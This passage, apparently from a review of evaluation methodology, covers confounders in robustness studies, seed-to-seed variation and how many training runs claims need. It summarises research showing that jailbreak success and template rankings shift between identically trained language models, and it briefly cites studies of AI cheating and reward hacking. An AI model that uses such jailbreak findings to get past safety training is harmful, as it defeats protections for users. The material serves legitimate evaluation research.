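The supervised models look the most vulnerable, but the equation predicts nearly all of that from their smaller size and smaller datasets. The self-supervised models do 2.6 points better than predicted. Four of the 11 belong to the DINOv2 family, whose developers selected its training images carefully, so the data could explain the difference. The conclusion's wording fits these averages better than the abstract's.

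The averages do not settle the question, however, because every contrastive model was trained on at least 400 million images and every supervised model on at most 14 million. Comparing the two objectives at the same dataset size therefore requires assuming that the fitted line holds at sizes where one group has no models.

### Factors that always occur together

If two factors always occur together in a collection, such as caption training and web images, no regression can separate their effects.

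Research on distribution shifts, which are natural changes in the test images such as sketches in place of photographs, ran into this problem in 2022. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, compared more than 200 classifiers and left adversarial attacks for later work. They called a model robust if it had a high clean accuracy and kept at least 90% of it under the shift. The three models that met this standard for natural shifts shared four properties:

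- training on matching images with captions
- more than 400 million training images with imperfect labels
- a large network
- enough training to reach a high clean accuracy

Every robust model had all four. Some models had learned from a billion images without captions and were not robust. The lack of captions could explain this, but so could the images, because the models trained with captions had learned from different ones.

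Fang and colleagues retrained models to separate the effect of CLIP's captions from that of its training images. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained a CLIP model on the images with that text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The captions did not make the model more robust. Across all their experiments, CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse training images. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied web images without labelling them.

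In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) followed up their meta-analysis by training more than 25 models under controlled conditions and comparing them with over 650 released ones. In the controlled experiments, caption training gave no advantage in robustness at any dataset size up to 2.4 million images.

The two kinds of evidence conflicted on transformers. In the controlled experiments, a ResNet-50 was more robust than a transformer of similar size at every dataset size. But transformers made up only 204 of the 650 released models and 60 of the 100 most robust. Feuer and colleagues attribute the difference to newer transformer designs in the collection, which the controlled comparison mostly left out. They trust results more when both approaches support them, and they warn that a study of released models "cannot carefully control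 for architectural and/or algorithmic confounding factors".

### Models from the same family

The 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested provide less information than 36 independent observations would. Twelve are versions of CLIP, and four are DINOv2 models of different sizes. Models in a family often share code, data and training settings, including unpublished settings. They can also share weaknesses. In this study, the most damaging mask tended to be the same throughout a family.

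When estimating an average, n models that come in families of m are about as informative as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent models, where r is the correlation between two members of a family. For example, 36 models in families of three with a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 18 independent models.

Ignoring such dependence makes results look too precise. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of language models, estimates one coefficient at 0.114 and calculates its 95% interval in several ways. The interval runs from 0.08 to 0.15 when the analysis accounts only for similarity between answers to the same test item. It runs from 0.01 to 0.21, nearly three times as wide, when the analysis includes random variation between both items and models. Researchers can make the same adjustment for model families.

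Researchers can also compare each model only with others in its family by giving each family its own constant in a regression. This constant, called a family fixed effect, removes the influence of everything the family's members have in common. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method to study cheating by 44 versions of AI models. To test whether families differ at all, it compares the share of variation that lies between families with the share found after shuffling the family labels, repeated 10,000 times. It also repeats the analysis with one family left out at a time to check whether a result depends on a single developer.

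Both methods would suit a robustness study, within limits. Fixed effects cannot estimate the influence of anything that stays constant within families. All four DINOv2 models learned from the same 142 million images, so they can help estimate the effect of model size but not of data. A study also needs enough families. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had only three, and in one of its experiments the data could support estimates of just two of the six kinds of variation between families in the statistical model.

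### Matched pairs

The most informative comparison within a collection is often between two models that differ in one documented way. Zimmerli and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on 400 million images and a version of the same size trained on 2.5 billion images selected by a similar method. The success rate fell from 27.1% to 24.3%, or 3.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, far more than the 0.46 from the combined equation.

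A second pair of models, two versions of the self-supervised transformer BEiTv2, shows a similar pattern. They have the same architecture and size, but one was also fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million images. Its success rate was 20.1%, compared with 25.4% for the version that used only the 1.2 million images of standard ImageNet.

The models in each pair differ in more than one way. Zimmerli and colleagues describe the CLIP models as having identical architectures, but the names in their list indicate different activation functions. The second BEiTv2 model had an extra stage of training as well as extra data. About half of its 5.3-point advantage comes from two of the 24 tests, one with a noisy background and one with a polygon mask.

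An average can also hide large differences between models. Two of the CLIP models have the same listed architecture and scored 24.0% and 24.3% overall, but they were trained on different image collections. The first was less vulnerable to shifts in hue (10.8% versus 14.5%) but more vulnerable to the most opaque circles (87.7% versus 77.3%).

Hesse and colleagues compared whole groups of matched models. For each question, they selected architectures that were available in both versions and averaged the scores. They measured adversarial robustness with two gradient attacks and repeated the comparisons with AutoAttack. The scores below are accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy:

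| Change | Architectures | Gradient attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs: ImageNet to ImageNet-21k | 14 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Transformers: ImageNet to ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.21 to 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.05 |
| Standard recipe to A1 recipe | 19 | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 to 0.52 | 0.04 to 0.68 |

More data made little difference to the CNNs' robustness and may have made the transformers slightly less robust, although the statistical evidence for that decrease is weak. Gradient attacks and coloured masks test different things, so these findings do not contradict the BEiTv2 result, but the equations of Zimmerli and colleagues should not be used to predict resistance to gradient attacks.

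The A1 recipe trains for 600 epochs with an unusual loss and strong augmentation. It seems to give almost as much robustness as adversarial training under the gradient attacks, but the benefit nearly disappears under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves images further from the boundaries between classes. It is at least as plausible that the simpler attacks failed, since training choices can leave a model with gradients that make such attacks ineffective. The AutoAttack results are an imperfect check because nearly all ordinary models score close to zero, which hides differences between them. The adversarially trained models also score higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks, so the two tests probably used different budgets. Matching the architectures removes one confounder, but the results of a weak attack can still be unreliable.

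The choice of models can change the sign of a correlation. In a small pool resembling one from an earlier study, Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation. The correlation was negative among the CNNs and positive among the transformers. The A1 models could explain part of the negative correlation. They have high scores under the gradient attacks but an average corruption score of 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the same architectures with standard training.

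### Comparing with several reference points

When no single match is clearly right, a study can report several. Bunzel did this in VanillaBench to measure how much clean accuracy robust models give up. The table shows how far the 186 robust models from RobustBench fall below different ordinary models in clean accuracy, as an average in percentage points:

| Ordinary model used for comparison | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
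|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Best model up to the same year | 11.9 | 7.7 | 29.4 | 17.8 |
| Best model listed as using no extra data | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Median model | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| Same or similar architecture | 7.6 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Exactly the same architecture | 7.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 |

Matching by year hardly changes the results, because the best ordinary models appeared early and few later ones improved on them. Matching by extra data changes nothing in the third row, probably because the labels are wrong. The best ImageNet model labeled as trained without extra data has the same 91.0% accuracy as the best model overall, CoCa, which was pretrained on far more data than ImageNet. Bunzel acknowledges that the labels, which come from a public leaderboard, may be unreliable.

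Architecture makes the largest difference, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximations. For example, Bunzel compares robust versions of WRN-70-16 with an ordinary WRN-40-8, which is much shallower, because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary WRN-70-16. Using only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but it also reduces the number of models from 38 to 10, so the smaller gap may be due to which models remain.

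Bunzel overstates how well matching architectures isolates the effect of adversarial training, since the training recipes can still differ. The ImageNet comparisons use ordinary models trained with their original recipes, even where weights from improved recipes exist. They may therefore compare a robust model trained with a modern recipe to an ordinary model trained with an older one, which would make the downside of robustness look smaller than it is.

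The 17.9-point gap to the best model is relevant to a company that could deploy any ImageNet model, while the 8.5-point gap to models with the same architecture is a better starting point for a researcher studying adversarial training. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because the average gap has the same sign for every reference and dataset, and no robust model beat its architecture match by more than 0.4 points.

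## Telling a training method from a single training run

Researchers can know every setting in a training recipe and still not know how robust its models usually are, because chance affects every training run. Let μ be the average robust accuracy of the models that a recipe produces. The score of the checkpoint from run j is then

$$R_j = \mu + b_j + e_j$$

where b_j is the distance of that run from the average and e_j is the error from testing a limited number of inputs. Testing more inputs reduces e_j but leaves b_j unchanged. Only further runs can show how large b_j tends to be, which is why Reznik and colleagues could not separate a model family from one trained instance. The failed retraining of a published CIFAR-10 model was informative only because an earlier team had measured the variation between runs of a similar recipe.

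### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The paper illustrates this with an epidemic. Early case counts show the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.4 and D = 5. Both pairs fit the early data but forecast different epidemics. In the paper's simulation, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

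Ordinary test images can similarly leave open how a network will handle altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical settings and different seeds, then tested them on ordinary images, on four kinds of heavily corrupted image, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and places:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
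|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about a third of pairs of runs would differ by more than 3.4 points in accuracy on pixelated images. Choosing the run with the best ordinary accuracy would not help much, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images. Runs also vary when they start from the same pretrained network. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of one larger pretrained network, accuracy on images with changed contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

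A theoretical result in the same paper comes closer to an adversarial attack than any of these tests. For simple regression networks with random first-layer weights, a small shift of the inputs chosen to harm one network can triple its error but hardly affect another network with different random weights. Real image classifiers share more weaknesses than these networks do, or transfer attacks would rarely work. Still, *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports that image models with different initial weights had similar accuracy and similar resistance to attack, but the same attack found different adversarial examples for each. Two runs can therefore have the same robust accuracy and fail on different perturbations.

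### Seed variation in image classifiers

For adversarially trained classifiers, overall robust accuracy varies little from run to run. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) repeated standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times. Robust accuracy under a 100-step attack averaged 52.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. The paper's own method averaged 54.91% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so differences between seeds cannot explain the gain. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also found stable results over five seeds, and ten runs by Gowal and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points.

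The variation can be somewhat larger under other attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained classifiers to resist attacks that change only a few pixels, and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs of each method. Randomness in the attack adds very little variation. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four checkpoints, the scores hardly changed.

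Networks with ordinary training can vary far more. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. At a budget of 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, although ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness reached 11.8 points.

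The MNIST figure depends partly on the perturbation budget used. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. With a drop this steep, networks whose provable limits differ by about a seventh can have very different scores at one fixed budget. The verification program also had only five minutes per image, so some networks with low scores may have been harder to verify without being easier to attack.

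Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. Those gains range from 2 to 10 points and have no confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are unconvincing. The missing intervals are a weakness, but many of those papers train networks specifically for robustness, while Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training. Adversarial training includes the attack in the training objective, so the resulting robustness plausibly depends less on the random seed. Le and Cao would need to rerun the published methods to show that seeds could account for the gains.

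How much results vary between seeds also depends on the method. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two ways of making a model harder to fine-tune for harmful uses. After one fine-tuning attack, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 with the first seed, lower (better) than BECON's 27.5. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times. A study that used only the first seed would have wrongly ranked RepNoise ahead, and an evaluator who assumed that RepNoise varied as little as BECON would have been confident in that ranking.

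### The same data and a different run

In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues published *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which measures how much the pretraining run affects a language model's resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Their base models come from *DataDecide* (2025), a suite of 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three seeds. A data recipe is a training corpus with its filtering, deduplication and mixing choices. Chang and colleagues used the one-billion-parameter models because DataDecide completed three full runs per recipe only at that size.

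Two copies of each of the 75 base models received the same safety training, except that the training examples were in a different order. The training consisted of fine-tuning on example conversations, including refusals, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. Each of the resulting 150 models then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a separate classifier judged whether each response was a refusal. A prompt's success rate against a model is the share of those 20 responses that were not refusals.

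To compare two models, Chang and colleagues correlated their success rates across all the prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for this noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' measured rates. Each reliability estimate comes from correlating the rates from half of a model's responses with those from the other half, then adjusting the result to the full 20 responses. If two models' rates correlate at 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.94, the corrected correlation is 0.76/0.94, or 0.81.

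The table shows the main results. The third column gives the share of prompts that succeed at least nine times in ten on the other model, among those that do so on one model. The last column compares pairs of attack templates, which are reusable texts that can surround different requests. Chang and colleagues took pairs in which one template led the other by 10 to 20 points on the first model, and the column shows how often the order reversed on the second.

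| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Leads that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 data recipes. The data mattered less than the seed, although Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that it would matter at least as much.

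The best attack also depends on the run. Out of 91 templates, the same one was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A red team that finds the best template for one checkpoint has therefore learned little about which template would be best on another run of the same recipe.

Strong jailbreaks still worked on other runs, however. The 10% of prompts that succeeded most often on one model succeeded only about 7% less often, in relative terms, on a model from another training run on the same data. Only about 0.2% of prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other. A new run mostly changes how the attacks rank and the results for prompts that work some of the time.

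### Which prompts succeed and how often

The correlation between two models' success rates across prompts doesn't measure how high those rates are. If every prompt succeeds ten points more often on one model than on the other, the correlation is still 1. Two models can also have the same average success rate and fail on entirely different prompts.

Pretraining data matters more for the average rate than for the choice of prompts. Across the 150 models, the data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in the average success rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for the data recipe is 12% to 70%) and depend on the classifier that judges the responses. With a second classifier, the data recipe accounted for only 23% and the pretraining run for 49%, the largest share.

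Chang and colleagues also compared pairs of data recipes using the average success rate of one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the recipes ranked in the opposite order from their averages across all six models. The share was 14.8% for pairs whose six-model averages differed by at least two points. The true error rate is probably slightly higher, because each six-model average includes the model being tested.

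### Rerunning the same seed

The seed does not fully determine the outcome of training, so publishing it with the recipe may not let a developer recreate a lost model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its own seed, with identical initial weights and the same data in the same order. After safety training, models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For this data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models from the same run. Repeating the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the additional similarity that comes from sharing a run.

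The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet their models correlated at only 0.851, so a change of equipment does not explain the remaining differences. The likely cause is rounding, which the seed does not control. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. In single precision, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and with common settings their order can vary from one run to the next.

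Training then amplifies these rounding differences. In a test with three 1B runs from one seed, the weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first update and by about 2% after 100 updates. By the end of full training, the distance between one of the reruns and the original model was 94% of the distance between models from different seeds. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, had found the same kind of instability on a smaller scale, where random variation in how low-level GPU software runs could affect a model as much as a new set of initial weights.

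Chang and colleagues also made two partial reruns, one that reused only the original's initial weights and one that reused only its data order. Reusing either one alone did not make the models detectably more similar. Publishing the seed is still worthwhile because it lets others check the starting point, but only the trained weights preserve the model.

### How far the jailbreak results extend

All the main results come from models with a billion parameters. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect at 150 million and 300 million parameters with one data recipe, but much larger models remain untested. A single 7B run in an earlier study they cite took about 15,000 GPU hours.

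A more serious limit is that every model in the main experiment had the same safety data, from a public collection called Tülu 3. When Chang and colleagues replaced it with other public safety data, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from different runs did. But two models from the same run, one with each set of safety data, correlated at only 0.558. Changing the safety data altered which prompts succeeded more than changing the pretraining run did. It also cut the average success rate for the main data recipe from about 49% to 25%. The paper's conclusion that jailbreaks depend more on the run than on the data therefore applies to pretraining data, with the safety training held fixed.

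The classifier also missed many refusals, which inflated its average success rate. It reported 52.8%, but human checks of a sample suggest a true rate nearer 27.8%. These errors do not seem to explain the difference between runs. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had produced them, and their labels also showed more similarity within a run than between runs.

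### How many runs a claim needs

The paper's figures make it possible to work out how many runs a comparison of two data recipes needs. One model's average success rate typically misses the average for its recipe by 3.44 points. With n pretraining runs per recipe, each with one round of safety training, the standard error is 3.44/√n, or 1.99 points for three runs. The difference between two recipes has a standard error √2 times as large, because both averages are uncertain. For an observed difference of d points, the 95% interval excludes zero if

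$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{1.96 \times 3.44}{d}\right)^2$$

For planning, the last column below gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The formula for this column uses 2.80 instead of 1.96.

| Difference between recipes | Runs per recipe if a study observes it | Runs per recipe to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 2 |
| 5 points | 4 | 8 |
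| 3 points | 11 | 21 |
| 2 points | 23 | 47 |
| 1 point | 91 | 186 |

These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if the variation between runs were known. A team that has to estimate the variation from its own runs needs six runs per recipe instead of four to support an observed difference of five points. Chang and colleagues correctly suggest that three runs per recipe give a clearer comparison than one, but three runs support only differences of about 5.5 points or more. Two of their data recipes chosen at random would typically differ by about four points.

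Safety training for one 1B model took about 30 GPU hours, compared with about 745 for pretraining, but repeating only the safety training reduces the error just a little. One pretraining run with four safety-training seeds still has a standard error of 2.93 points, while two pretraining runs with one seed each have 2.43. With a single pretraining run, the standard error can't fall below about 2.7 points, however many times a team repeats the safety training.

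Comparing adversarially trained image classifiers takes far fewer runs. If the standard deviation is 0.23 points, a gap of more than about 0.64 points between two single checkpoints is unlikely to be due to chance in training. If large ImageNet models vary as little as the small CIFAR-10 models in these experiments, which is plausible but needs testing, then random seeds are unlikely to explain the five-point gap between architectures P and Q in the invented study of six ImageNet classifiers.

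### When only one run exists

Pretraining a very large model a dozen times for a robustness study is impractical, but an evaluator still has several ways to judge whether a claim about a training method is reasonable.

One option is to estimate the variation between training runs from smaller models trained with the same recipe and tested with the same measure of robustness. Three or more small runs show whether the method is stable, like BECON, or erratic, like RepNoise. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found only slight variation over five seeds on MNIST and then used one seed for each CIFAR-10 model. This is practical, but the MNIST result does not guarantee that CIFAR-10 models vary as little.

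Checkpoints saved near the end of a single run can also indicate how much a benchmark score would vary between runs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures the noise in a score as the standard deviation over the last n checkpoints, divided by their average. If five checkpoints score 40%, 42%, 41%, 43% and 39%, the average is 41%, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and the noise is 3.9%. The researchers trained 20 billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks with more noise between late checkpoints also had more noise between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

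This method needs no extra training, but the developer has to release intermediate checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, not on attacks. The late checkpoints of one run share its history, so comparing them can't show whether a weakness they all have would be absent from other runs. To test jailbreaks on them, an evaluator would first have to give each checkpoint the same safety training.

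An evaluator who ranks attacks can publish the results for every template so that others can check the order on other models. Even when one template led another by more than 20 points, the order reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between runs on the same data, so the evaluator should claim even a clear win only for the checkpoint tested.

### Hosted models that change

A company that offers a model only through an online interface can replace it during a study. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine such companies. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a name that users could pin to one fixed version. DeepSeek's public records show that the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of models over 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the interface was the one in the company's published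 safety evaluation.

Companies can also change the system around a model, including its hidden instructions, filters or numerical precision, without changing the weights. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure's default setup for OpenAI models included a content filter that OpenAI's own interface did not apply. A jailbreak may therefore fail on Azure because of the filter, so the result would not measure the model alone.

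Evaluators can cheaply test whether a model behind an API has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the letter "x", requests one token of output (a word or part of a word), and records the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing changes, so the test compares their averages over two periods and checks whether the difference is larger than random regrouping of the samples would produce. In controlled tests on small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

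One study tracked 189 hosted models for over four months and flagged more than 35 likely changes. The six providers with the highest rates averaged slightly more than one change per model per year. If changes come at random, a three-month evaluation at one of these providers has about a one in four chance of spanning a change. The study's test does not show whether a change affected safety, since new hardware can also trigger it. Only 23% of the models available on a large gateway supplied the probabilities the test needs. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a test that uses only the output text. It looks for prompts on which the model is close to switching between answers, because small changes to the model have large effects on those prompts.

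The fixed set of jailbreak prompts can serve as a further check. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 50 random prompts identified a model's pretraining run 98% of the time after the safety-training seed changed, but only 14% of the time after the safety data changed. A changed pattern of refusals is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that the company has switched to a new base model.

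The order of the tests matters too. If an evaluator tries attack A in March and attack B in May, a model update in April could account for the whole difference in their results. Alternating the attacks within each hour tests both on the same version. The evaluator should pin a dated version where possible, save every response with its time and the version name the interface returned, and repeat a fixed subset of prompts at the start, middle and end of testing. If the subset's results shift, the evaluator can analyse the periods separately. If the model's weights are public, running a downloaded copy avoids the problem. Publishing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, lets others confirm that they have the same checkpoint.
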